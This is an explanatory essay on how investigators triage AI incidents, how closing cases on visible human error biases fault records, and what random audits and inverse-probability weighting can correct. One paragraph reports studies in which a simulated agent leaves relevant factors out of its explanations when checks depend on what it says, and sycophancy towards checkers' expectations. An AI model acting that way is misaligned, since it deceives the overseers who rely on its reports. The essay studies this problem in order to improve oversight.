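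For years psychologists disagreed about whether people discount too much or too little, partly because they had no agreed standard for the right amount. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick proposed one in 1995. According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, it depends on four things: how common a cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes occur independently, and how many possible causes there are. All four matter in the crash example.

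If faults are present on 1% of trips instead of 10%, suspicion starts at 4% after a crash and falls to 2% when the officer finds the error. If the error alone causes a crash with probability 0.9, as driving the wrong way down a motorway might, suspicion falls almost exactly to the original 10%. If other causes, such as ice or other drivers, independently cause a crash on 5% of trips, suspicion starts at 23% and falls to 15%, because the fault and the error are not the only possible causes. The first and second calculations differ in whether they assume independence.

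*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an experiment by Morris and Larrick in which subjects read an essay supporting Fidel Castro. Subjects knew there was a 50% chance that the writer had chosen a side freely, and that otherwise the writer had been assigned one at random. When they learned that the side had been assigned, their belief that the writer favoured Castro fell significantly. That was reasonable, because the assignment fully explains the essay. A glance at a phone seldom explains a crash so completely, because most drivers who glance at a phone don't crash.

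In many experiments, people usually adjust their judgments in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. If triage officers reason the same way, they will tend to leave too much suspicion on the system after finding a human error, provided that they understand how the causes are related and someone asks them about the second cause. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about human-error explanations, which is that they lower suspicion of the system too far.

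Neither condition is guaranteed in triage. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about a man who starts sneezing in a stranger's house and may have either a cold or a cat allergy. The subjects built one or two complete stories, such as "he has a cold and there is no cat", more often than they traced the effect of each clue. The story in which he has both a cold and an allergy barely matters, because both are rare. In the first crash example, however, both causes are present in 108 of the 248 crashes with a fault.

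People can also lose interest in the second cause. For their 1977 report *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff gave 165 people short descriptions of 24 everyday events, each with two possible reasons. In one, Susan gives $25 to a cancer charity, and the possible reasons are that someone close to her recently died of cancer and that she often gives to charity. Subjects rated a reason as equally likely to have contributed whether they saw it alone or beside the other. But when they learned that one reason had definitely contributed, they rated the other lower in 44 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

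Shaklee and Fischhoff suggested that people look for causes until they have just enough to explain the event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. They called this the principle of minimal causation. It can be sound. If Susan had two possible reasons to give $25, and that is a small gift for her, one reason is probably enough to explain it, since both together would have led her to give more. But people often learn about one cause first by chance, and if the evidence for it is wrong, they may never consider the true one. In triage, the order in which people learn about causes is more predictable, because a police officer can see a phone but not the software.

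The habit seems fairly easy to weaken. In another experiment, 53 people made both judgments side by side after being told to be as accurate as possible. They lowered their rating of the other reason 38% of the time and raised it 33% of the time, so the average rating hardly changed. A form that asks for the probability of a system fault after the officer has recorded a human error might have a similar effect, though the people in the experiment were judging everyday events and had no backlog of cases to clear.

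People make a related mistake when deciding which evidence to ask for. In three experiments in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, people treated evidence as useless when two competing explanations predicted it equally well. Such evidence is useless only if exactly one of the explanations must be true. In the first calculation, a fault alone and an error alone predict the crash equally well, yet the crash raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31% and of a human error from 30% to 82%.

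Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019), in *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, tested whether such reasoning leads people to choose worse evidence. Their 178 participants worked through four scenarios, including an arson case and a suspected brain tumour. In each, they chose between a test that a rival cause could also turn positive and a test that the rival could not affect. They preferred the second test overall, by 54% to 35%. Where both causes were rare and the two tests were equally good at detecting the suspected one, only 23% chose the first test, although it was the better choice in 67% of cases under a Bayesian model using their own estimates. When both causes were common, the model's results matched their preference for the second test. A triage officer could make the same mistake by skipping a braking log because a distracted driver and a software failure would both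 show up as late braking.

### Where investigators stop

Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic stop rule for how far back to trace them. Every cause has causes of its own. For example, a driver looked away because the car was steering well, the car allowed this because its attention check was weak, and the check was weak because somebody chose a cheap sensor. The events alone don't determine which of these is the root cause.

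According to Rasmussen, analysts tend to stop when they run out of information or reach something abnormal but familiar that they can accept as an explanation, particularly if they know a remedy for it. An incident in which the driver was using a phone meets all these conditions on the first day. The software logs are missing, distracted driving is a familiar explanation, and the remedy is to tell drivers to put their phones away.

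Stopping there is different from explaining away, although both can leave the same words in the file. Explaining away means estimating a lower probability for the fault, which the officer can use to decide whether it is still worth investigating. An officer who applies a stop rule at the phone has made no such estimate, but the next reader may assume the officer judged a software fault unlikely.

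The causes investigators accept also depend on what they set out to find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual is based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. Investigators tend to find causes that fit the model, and the organisation then fixes those. If a manual has detailed questions about the operator's training and fatigue but only one line about software, its users will mostly find that the operator was tired or badly trained.

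Reiman and Rollenhagen add that accidents do not reliably correct such assumptions, because people can explain an accident in hindsight to fit what they already believed. An organisation that thinks its users are the weak point can then read each newly closed case as confirmation.

The more easily an investigator can find a human error, the less that error should count in the system's favour. The first calculation assumed that the officer finds an error only when there was one. Suppose instead that the officer examines the driver's conduct so thoroughly that half the drivers who did nothing relevant also get an error on their record, perhaps for driving slightly over the limit. Now 718 crashes have a recorded error instead of 648, and 178 of them involve a fault, so suspicion falls to 25%, not 17%. If the officer can find something wrong in every crash, suspicion stays at 31%.

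Stopping early also makes it hard to use later evidence. In the sneezing problem, paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. If a small dog then barks next door, the dog accounts for the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the cold more likely again. Similarly, if phone records showed that the driver's screen had lit up by itself and nobody was reading it, suspicion of the software should rise again. But if the officer has closed the case, probably nobody will request the records.

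### When a quick closure is rational

A triage officer can still reasonably rely on a strong prior when careful studies have shown that human error is common and system faults are rare. If faults are present on 1 trip in 1,000 and the rest of the first calculation is unchanged, the probability of a fault after a crash with a human error is about 0.2%. An officer who ignored the studies and opened 500 such cases would find about one fault, and the investigators could almost certainly do something more useful with that time.

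Suppose, however, that faults are still present on 10% of trips, but human errors on 90%. After a crash, the probability of a fault is 18%, and it falls only to 17% when the officer finds an error. A high rate of human error lowers suspicion of the system before anyone investigates, so finding an error in a particular case lowers it little further. If the causes are independent, the probability of a fault once an error is found doesn't depend on the rate of human error. It depends on how common faults are and how much a fault adds to the danger once a person has erred. The rate of human error alone is therefore not enough to justify closing a case quickly.

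A quick closure is therefore rational when:

- faults of the relevant kind are rare, according to tests or investigations that examined the system itself;
- the error could easily have caused the harm with the system working normally;
- the error is no more common when the fault is present, so nothing about the system invites it;
- the person was not there to catch the fault in question;
- the evidence for the error is reliable, and the investigator would not have found a similar error in almost any case.

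A drunk driver who overrides a well-tested system by holding down the accelerator probably meets all five. The distracted driver whose car failed to brake for a parked truck fails the fourth, and may fail the third. A clinician who accepts a wrong dose from a prescribing system would also fail the fourth if the hospital relied on clinicians to check doses.

The first condition is the hardest to keep meeting for AI systems, because developers update them. A fault rate measured on last year's software may not apply after an update, while drivers probably make mistakes much as they did before. Just after an update, a triage officer may have good figures on human error but hardly any on the updated system.

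Even when all five conditions hold, whether to close a case depends on how much harm a missed fault could cause. A 17% chance of a fault might be low enough to close a case about a scraped bumper but not one about a death. The number of similar cases also matters. If an agency closes six separate crash cases, each with a 17% chance of a fault, the chance that at least one involved a fault is about two in three.

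## How selective investigation distorts the record

An officer who closes a case quickly relies on an estimate of how often AI systems are at fault, and that estimate comes largely from earlier investigations. If earlier officers seldom investigated cases with a visible human error, the record will contain few AI faults from such cases, however many there were. The next officer may take the record as evidence that these cases are safe to close.

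### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this verification bias. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a more definitive check, such as a biopsy. But doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose test was negative, so most of the cancers the test missed stay unknown. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that leaving out the unchecked patients biases the estimate of the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects.

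*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. The test had detected 26 of the 33 cancers the biopsies found, so its sensitivity appeared to be 79%. But doctors had biopsied more than half of the patients with a positive test and only 51 of the 833 with a negative one. Seven of those 51 had cancer. If the same proportion held for all 833, the test missed about 114 cancers, and its sensitivity was only 29%.

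Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among the checked patients with a given test result and applies it to everyone with that result.

When an incident involves a visible human error, the people triaging it act as if they had tested the AI system and found no fault, so they don't check it.

### A thousand incidents

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 incident reports, 200 of which involve an AI fault. Investigators examine 5% of the cases with a visible human error and 80% of the others, choosing at random within each group. They find every AI fault in the cases they examine.

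| | Human error visible | No human error visible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Incidents with an AI fault | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Cases investigated | 35 | 240 | 275 |
| Faults confirmed | 6 | 64 | 70 |

The agency records 70 of the 200 faults. Only 6 of those 70 (9%) occurred alongside a human error, compared with 60% of all 200. The record also makes the triage rule look more effective than it is. Cases without a visible human error contain only 40% of all faults but 91% of the recorded ones, so the rule seems to direct investigators to nearly all faults.

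The agency still has a good reason to favour cases without a visible human error. Investigators find a fault in 27% of those cases, compared with 17% of cases where a human error is visible. If they had picked 275 of the 1,000 cases at random, they would have expected to find 55 faults instead of 70.

The mistake is to count the faults without counting the cases examined. Both rates, 6 in 35 and 64 in 240, are correct. Similarly, De Groot and colleagues point out that when the result of a medical test alone determines who gets checked, the rate of disease among people with a given result is unbiased, even though the estimate of the test's sensitivity is wrong.

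The distortion is worse if a database treats closed cases as fault-free. Faults then seem to occur in 0.9% of incidents with a visible human error and 21% of those without one. This is a 25-fold difference, while the true difference is about 1.6-fold.

### How closures confirm themselves

Suppose the agency receives a similar 1,000 reports every year and divides its 275 investigations according to where it found faults the year before. Cases with a visible human error get 35 investigations in the first year, then 24, 16 and 10. By the fourth year, investigators find about 2 of the 120 faults in those cases. Yet the total number of faults they find rises from 70 to 72, so the policy appears to be working.

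Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled a similar process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, choosing each area with a probability equal to its share of the crimes recorded so far. They proved that if visits find crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, and only crimes found on visits enter the record, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

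In triage, the equivalent of residents' reports would be evidence that arrives regardless of what the agency investigates, such as a lawsuit or a manufacturer's own recall. Both models also assume that people learn from raw counts. An agency that compared the rates, 17% and 27%, would have no reason to keep cutting its investigations of human-error cases.

### Weighting the cases back

The agency can correct its count by giving each confirmed fault a weight of one divided by the case's chance of being investigated. This is inverse-probability weighting. A case with a 5% chance of investigation stands for 20 cases, and a case with an 80% chance stands for 1.25:

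6 / 0.05 + 64 / 0.8 = 120 + 80 = 200

In the corrected figures, 120 of the 200 faults occurred alongside a human error, which matches the true share of 60%. The Begg and Greenes method gives the same answer in this simple case because it applies the rate of 6 in 35 to all 700 incidents.

The answer is exact only because the example assumes that the 35 cases contain exactly the expected number of faults. A real random sample might contain 4 or 9, and each additional fault raises the estimate by 20. The standard error of the 120 is about 45:

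700 × √(0.171 × 0.829 / 35) ≈ 45

Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 30 to 210 faults, so the share of faults that occur alongside a human error could be anything from under a third to nearly three-quarters. The estimate of 80 faults in the other cases is more precise, with a standard error below 10, because investigators examined most of those cases. The diaphanography study's estimate of sensitivity is also imprecise. Arifin and Yusof give a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 55% after inverse-probability weighting.

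### What breaks the correction

Weighting works only if the investigated cases are like the closed ones in the same group. That probably wasn't true in the diaphanography study, because a doctor who ordered a biopsy despite a negative test may have felt a lump. If so, the 51 biopsied patients were more likely to have cancer than the other 782, and the estimate of 114 missed cancers is too high.

Investigators might open a human-error case only when something else about it looks odd. If 12 of their 35 cases had a fault, weighting would give 240 faults among the 700 incidents, twice the true number. If they instead chose cases with unusually clear evidence against the driver and found 3 faults, weighting would give 60, half the true number. The agency can adjust for the reasons it recorded for choosing cases, but as de Groot and colleagues point out, nobody can test from the same data whether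 unrecorded reasons also mattered. And if the agency never investigates a certain kind of case, such as crashes with drunk drivers, weighting cannot recover the faults in them because it has no cases to weight.

The correction also assumes that investigators find every fault that is present. If they stop at the driver's mistake in half the human-error cases that have a fault, they confirm 3 faults instead of 6. The weighted estimate falls to 60, and the share of faults that occurred alongside a human error appears to be 43%.

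A weaker check on some cases has a similar effect. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who could fully straighten an injured elbow could safely go without an X-ray. Doctors planned to X-ray patients who could not straighten it and make a follow-up phone call to those who could, but 181 of those who could had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the estimates, being able to straighten the elbow no longer ruled out a fracture reliably enough to meet the study's 97% target. A triage office would make the same mistake if it gave human-error cases a quick desk review and then recorded that it had found no AI fault.

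Weighting also doesn't account for incidents that nobody reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Biases multiply across these filters. If incidents with a human error have a 70% chance of passing each of three filters and other incidents have a 90% chance, 34% of the human-error incidents get through all three, compared with 73% of the others.

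The filters can also favour AI explanations. The same framework lists dramatic, novel and unambiguously AI-related harms among those most likely to reach a database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so a database that relied on the headline would have recorded an AI fault that the investigation did not support.

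### Training a screening model on closed cases

An agency with too many reports might train a model to pick out the ones worth investigating. If developers label every closed case "no fault", a model trained on the 1,000 incidents will estimate the chance of a fault at 0.9% when a human error is visible and 21% when none is, so it will rank human-error cases last. Officers who follow the ranking will close them, and those closures will become training data for the next version.

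*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes this loop in medicine. Doctors test one group of patients less often, and researchers label untested patients as healthy. The model learns to underestimate that group's risk, and doctors who follow it continue to test the group too little. If the two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, however, the model cannot tell them apart and ranks patients in both equally well. A screening model for incidents would lack that protection, because the report mentions the driver's phone.

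Researchers already use such labels for incident triage. In *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained models on 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system. A committee had reviewed 2,675 of them and judged 1,037 to be high-severity. For one of their two datasets, the researchers assumed that the 98,564 reports the committee had not reviewed were not high-severity. They noted that this reflected the hospital's decisions and did not mean that the reports raised no safety concerns.

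On a test set drawn from all the reports, their best model placed 77% of the known high-severity events in its top 200, compared with 21% for the severity ratings of the staff who submitted the reports. The model was much better than those ratings at finding the events that the hospital's experts would have found. But if specialists had missed a serious event, the model would have scored better by ranking it low. The model also predicts severity, not cause, so the study does not show whether it would miss AI faults when a human error is visible.

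Leaving the closed cases out of the training data would solve the problem in the 1,000-incident example, because the investigated cases have the right fault rates. But this approach can fail badly when investigators choose cases for reasons that are missing from the model's input data. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on heart tracings from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would then have a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers scored them by how often they ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against deaths and other serious cardiac events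 within 30 days, and the scores were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

The likely reason is that doctors sent patients with normal-looking tracings for the test only when something else worried them, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal tracing could therefore be a sign of disease among the tested patients. The change of outcome may explain part of the drop, but models the researchers trained to detect types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients.

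Schubert and colleagues also tried inverse-probability weighting in a simulation. The model's score stayed at 0.38 when the weights were based only on information available to the model, but rose to 0.64 when they were based on the true chances of testing. By the same mechanism, a screening model could overestimate AI faults in human-error cases if investigators had opened those cases only after a tip-off that the reports didn't mention.

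### The case for random audits

When the agency audits closed cases at random, it sets each case's chance of selection, so it knows the correct weights and no hidden reason can affect which cases it picks.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, and many more that it picks because they look suspicious. It uses the random audits, but not the targeted ones, to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train the model that scores returns for suspicion.

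*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past IRS data to simulate different ways of choosing 600 audits a year. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment across all taxpayers was off by about 16%. Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut that error to about 6% and still recovered $41.3 million. Choosing all of them at random recovered only $12.7 million, and 53% of those audits found little or nothing, compared with 37% when every audit was chosen by predicted underpayment.

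The chances of selection need not be equal. Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that favours suspicious returns but gives every return a known chance of selection. It recovered $41.5 million with almost no bias, although its estimates varied widely between simulations. Random audits also have limits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that the IRS's random audits understate evasion by people with higher incomes.

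In the 1,000-incident example, the agency could move 35 investigations from cases without a visible human error to randomly chosen cases with one. It would expect to find about three fewer faults, and the standard error of the estimate of 120 would fall from 45 to about 32.

Random audits also weaken the incentive to blame the user. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models checkers who concentrate on surprising reports, which makes it more attractive to tell them what they already expect. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations of which factors influenced a language model's answer. When the chance of a check depended on the explanation, a simulated rational agent left out factors that had mattered. The agent became truthful again when every explanation had a minimum chance of being checked, whatever it said. A company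 has a similar reason to report user error if it knows that such a report will probably close the case.

The rarer AI faults are, the more audits an agency needs to find one. If 17% of closed human-error cases involve an AI fault, 16 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the agency needs 299 audits for the same chance. Finding no faults in 16 audits would be good evidence against a rate of 17%, but it could not show that faults are rare enough to ignore in cases where someone died.

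## Experiments on investigators and on blame

Random audits can show how many closed cases involved an AI fault, but not why investigators missed it. Experiments can help explain that, because researchers can give many people the same incident and change one detail, such as a worker's safety record. But the task has to resemble the real job. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* that investigators must decide what information to gather as well as interpret it, and that earlier studies of bias had not reproduced this. They had participants carry out simulated investigations instead.

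The psychologist Carla MacLean used a simulated investigation to measure how people divide the cause of an incident between a person and a piece of equipment. The equipment was a truck tire, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

### A worker and an exploding tire

In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave 153 undergraduates and then 39 professional investigators a scenario in which a worker replaces a truck tire and fills it with air. As the worker reaches to shut off the air valve, the tire explodes and injures a bystander. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) published a journal version, *Investigating Industrial Investigation*.

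Before they saw the incident, participants read one safety report about the worker and one about the tire. For half of them, the worker's report described a history of unsafe behaviour and the tire's was neutral. For the others, the tire had the bad record. As practice, participants then explained how the worker or tire with the bad record could have caused an invented accident. When MacLean piloted this step, several professionals objected that they did not have enough information to suggest a cause. For the main experiment, MacLean told the professionals to imagine that a thorough investigation had already found the cause.

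Participants next read a one-page summary of the explosion and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tire and other factors. They also rated their confidence and said what further information they wanted. Then they received two more pieces of evidence and answered the same questions again. MacLean had chosen this evidence to be balanced. In pilot tests, one piece led people to assign 74% of the cause to the worker, and the other led them to assign 73% to the tire.

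The safety reports strongly affected the students' first answers. Students who had read about an unsafe worker assigned 61% of the cause to the worker and 27% to the tire. For those who had read about an unsafe tire, the figures were 36% and 55%. The professionals held a bad record against the worker more than against the tire. Those who had read about an unsafe worker initially blamed the worker more than the tire, but those who had read about an unsafe tire blamed the two about equally.

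Over both rounds, the professionals assigned 45% of the cause to the worker and 30% to the tire. The new evidence was balanced, with one piece pointing to the worker and the other to the tire, but it did not bring the two figures closer together. After seeing it, the professionals assigned 51% to the worker and 28% to the tire. Students and professionals both tended to rate each new piece of evidence as supporting their original explanation.

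MacLean attributes participants' general focus on the worker to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. On this account, a report about an unsafe worker reinforced participants' existing tendency, and a report about an unsafe tire partly offset it.

### Is the tilt a mistake?

MacLean treats an equal split as the objective answer and the safety records as irrelevant, but both assumptions are open to challenge. A worker who often skips safety steps is more likely to have skipped one on the day of the explosion, so the record does provide weak evidence about the cause. The professionals may also have known from experience how often exploding tires result from the way someone inflated them.

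That experience could be a sound prior. MacLean cites an estimate that human error directly causes 70% of industrial incidents, and an investigator who relied on it would lean towards blaming the worker in an ambiguous case. But as MacLean notes, such estimates probably come from investigators' own reports, so they may contain the same bias.

The answer form also limited what participants could express. MacLean told the professionals to consider only direct causes and to leave out root causes such as poor training, supervision or maintenance. An investigator who thought bad training had led to the worker's mistake still had to assign the mistake to the worker. If a driver looked away because a car's attention check was weak, the same form would count that as a human cause. The 45% does not show whether investigators would have asked why the worker erred.

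The experiment also had no group without a bad safety record, so it cannot show how far people lean towards blaming the worker when they have no such information. MacLean and Dror (2023) addressed this more directly in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*. They asked professionals and students to divide the cause of an incident between a worker and a tire, using a summary written to implicate both equally, and combined the results with those of two earlier studies that used the same summary. The professionals' tilt towards human error was 0.97 standard deviations, about three times the students' 0.32.

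The professionals were also confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective. A larger tilt among experienced people could reflect either a bias they learned on the job or accurate knowledge about tires. The study cannot distinguish between these because the explosion was invented, so there is no true cause to check their conclusions against. All three sets of results also depend on the same summary, so they show that the effect recurs with this incident, but not how large it would be in others.

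Professionals often begin real investigations with the kind of background information that MacLean supplied. In MacLean's survey of Canadian investigators, 70% of the 153 who answered said they typically knew the people involved before they started, and 76% knew the equipment. Of all 169 respondents, 86% thought the best investigator would have at least some knowledge of the people, equipment or job. They mostly said this knowledge helped in collecting and interpreting information, but more often described it as a hindrance when making decisions.

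### What investigators ask for

On average, 35% of the information the professionals requested concerned the worker, 34% the tire and 23% other factors. The safety reports had no overall effect on what they requested. If blaming the worker had narrowed their investigation, they should have asked mostly about the worker, so these results are evidence that investigators who lean towards human error still look at the equipment.

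However, the average could conceal differences between groups. MacLean found a statistically significant interaction among the safety record, the training some participants had received, the type of information and the stage of the investigation. MacLean did not explore it further because one group had only four people. The students' search was less balanced. They asked about the worker and the tire equally at first, but more about the worker after the extra evidence.

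The professionals also still thought they needed more information. On a scale from 1 (no more information needed) to 9 (far more needed), they averaged 7.0 after the summary and 5.4 after the extra evidence. The students' average fell from 6.1 to 3.6. Experience seems to have made people less willing to stop investigating.

In *Strategies of Information Search in Causal Analysis* (1982), Shaklee and Fischhoff, who proposed the principle of minimal causation, got a less reassuring result. Participants who already knew that one cause was probably involved tended to seek more information about that cause and neglect the alternatives. An investigator who searched this way might request the driver's phone records, then the driver's history of traffic offences, and never ask for the braking log.

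The results may differ because MacLean's form listed the worker, the tire and other factors each time participants chose what information to request, which reminded them to consider the tire. Participants also gave up nothing by making a request, and did not have to wait for an answer or persuade a manufacturer to provide one, so it was sensible to ask about everything. A triage officer with a backlog has to give up something else to make the same request.

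Investigators can also choose their next step based on who suggests it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* describes an exercise in which 40 professional investigators considered a case where a logging boat sank, killing its operator. Two officers, one with a background in industry and the other in public safety, each proposed a way to find out why the boat had taken on water. The researchers swapped the proposals between the officers so that neither proposal was always tied to the same background.

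Twenty-six investigators chose the industry officer's proposal and 14 chose the public safety officer's. If the officers' backgrounds had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The preference may also have been reasonable. The investigators later explained that colleagues from industry understood well how work systems operate. In an AI incident, the person with the most technical credibility may work for the system's developer, so a similar preference could lead investigators to accept the developer's suggestion about where to look.

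### Training people to resist the bias

MacLean showed some participants a slide show of about a minute and a half before the main incident. It defined tunnel vision, gave examples from industrial investigations and urged them to consider other explanations. They then had to pass a quiz on it. The comparison group of students watched optical illusions instead.

| | Students, untrained | Students, trained | Professionals, untrained | Professionals, trained |
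|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cause assigned to factors other than the worker and tire | 7% | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| Need for more information (1–9) | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The training made both groups want more information, which is arguably the most important result for triage. It also reduced the effect of the worker's bad record. Untrained professionals who had read about an unsafe worker blamed the worker much more than the tire, while trained professionals did not blame either significantly more. But only six trained professionals had read about the unsafe worker, so a substantial difference could have gone undetected.

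The training had an unwelcome effect on students who had read about an unsafe tire. By the end, untrained students divided the cause about evenly between the worker and the tire, while trained students blamed the worker more. MacLean suggests that the trained students corrected for the source of bias they knew about, the tire's bad record, but overlooked their general tendency to blame people. Trained professionals who had read about the tire also blamed the worker more, but the difference was not significant.

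A similar warning could backfire in AI triage. Screeners who had read news stories about faulty driver-assistance software might try to compensate for them by giving the software the benefit of the doubt. If they already leaned towards blaming drivers, the warning would strengthen that bias.

Trained students were also less confident, rating their confidence at 69 out of 100, compared with 76 for untrained students. Among professionals who had read about an unsafe worker, those with training rated their confidence at 48 by the end, compared with 83 for those without. The figure for the trained professionals again comes from six people, whose answers varied widely. Training made no significant difference to the confidence of professionals who had read about an unsafe tire.

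Lower confidence could keep an investigator from closing a case too soon, but it could also keep a case open when the explanation is already right. The scenario has no known right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether training made people's confidence more accurate. Trained participants did not list significantly more possible causes than untrained ones, so they apparently learned to distrust their first explanation without getting better at thinking of others.

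In *Investigating Workplace Investigators* (2026), MacLean and Schael tested a more specific technique, separating opinions from potential facts in a witness statement. In a crash report, for example, "the driver was holding a phone" would be a potential fact and "the driver should have seen the truck" an opinion. Professionals and students received biasing background information and then a statement that mixed the two. Some participants separated them before judging the statement, and others afterwards.

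People who sorted the statement first mistook fewer opinions for facts. Professionals who did so also rated the statement as less useful for diagnosing the cause. But the order made no difference to how credible participants found the witness or which causes they thought likely. This is unsurprising in the crash example, because the phone is a fact and stays in the file after a screener removes every opinion.

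Telling people about bias seems to do even less. Coffeng found that 339 supervisory officers generally believed they were less biased than others. Informing them about the risks of bias neither made them more vigilant nor reduced that belief. Discussion among colleagues may not solve the problem either. In a separate field experiment with 47 groups, only a fifth reached the best decision, and most followed their majority's initial preference.

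Alliance Manchester Business School's *Managing psychological 'blind spots'* describes a more ambitious trial with 170 inspectors from three UK regulators, covering nuclear power, the environment, and rail and road. One group practised considering alternative explanations, monitoring their own assumptions and inviting colleagues to disagree. The comparison group took a course on qualitative research methods, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of attending any training. The inspectors were highly engaged, and many told focus groups that they valued the time to reflect on their thinking. But the school's account does not compare the two groups' judgments, so it does not show that the training worked. The school suggests that changing habits of thinking may take more than one session.

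### When people and machines share the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame when a person and an automated system share control. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

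In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly intervened, so only the secondary driver erred. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both erred. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both erred, they blamed the machine less.

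When a driver-assistance system fails to brake and the driver fails to notice, both have erred. Awad and colleagues predicted that the public would react too weakly to faults in such systems and warned against leaving safety standards to juries. Their participants gave the machine less of the blame even though they knew it had made an error. In triage, the person's error is often visible while the machine's is not, so people are even less likely to blame the machine.

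Other experiments found that people blame automation more. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, gave 284 people a story about a car accident and found that they held an AI driver more responsible than a human driver. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people took the difficulty of a situation into account but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers.

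Differences in study design could explain much of this conflict. Hong and colleagues and Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driver with a human driver in otherwise similar accidents. Their results suggest people hold machines to a higher standard. Awad and colleagues also examined accidents in which a human and a machine had both made errors, so participants could shift blame from one to the other. People could judge a driverless car harshly and still excuse a driver-assistance system when a distracted human was behind the wheel.

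If that is right, human-error explanations should be most persuasive where the law or the manual names a person as the backup, and should matter less for driverless cars, where there may be nobody else to blame. The experiments have not tested this directly, because they differ in their stories and questions as well as in whether the human and the machine shared control.

Clinicians who use AI are usually the responsible human. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had been sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. In a brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with 73% when an AI system had found the bleed that the radiologist missed.

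When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% of participants sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The system's mistake therefore gave the radiologist little protection. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI made errors, which suggests that information about a system's performance can change how people judge its user. However, participants decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. They could not hold the developer responsible or ask for an investigation of the software.

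### Deciding whether to investigate

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, come closer to the triage decision because they asked participants how important it was to investigate. The 212 participants included members of the public, healthcare staff and patient-safety experts. Each read about three hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, together with the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied the patient's outcome (little or no harm, severe harm, or death) but kept the events leading up to it the same.

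On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Their rating of the importance of investigating rose from 4.09 to 4.73. More participants also recommended punishing staff after a death. Expertise weakened but did not remove these tendencies. Of the 41 experts, 6 recommended punishment when there was little or no harm and 10 after a death.

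Blame and the wish to investigate therefore rose together, which fits poorly with the theory that blaming a person ends scrutiny. The difference between groups also fits poorly with it. The public held the staff more responsible than clinical experts did (3.67 versus 2.82), but both groups rated the importance of investigating at about 4.4.

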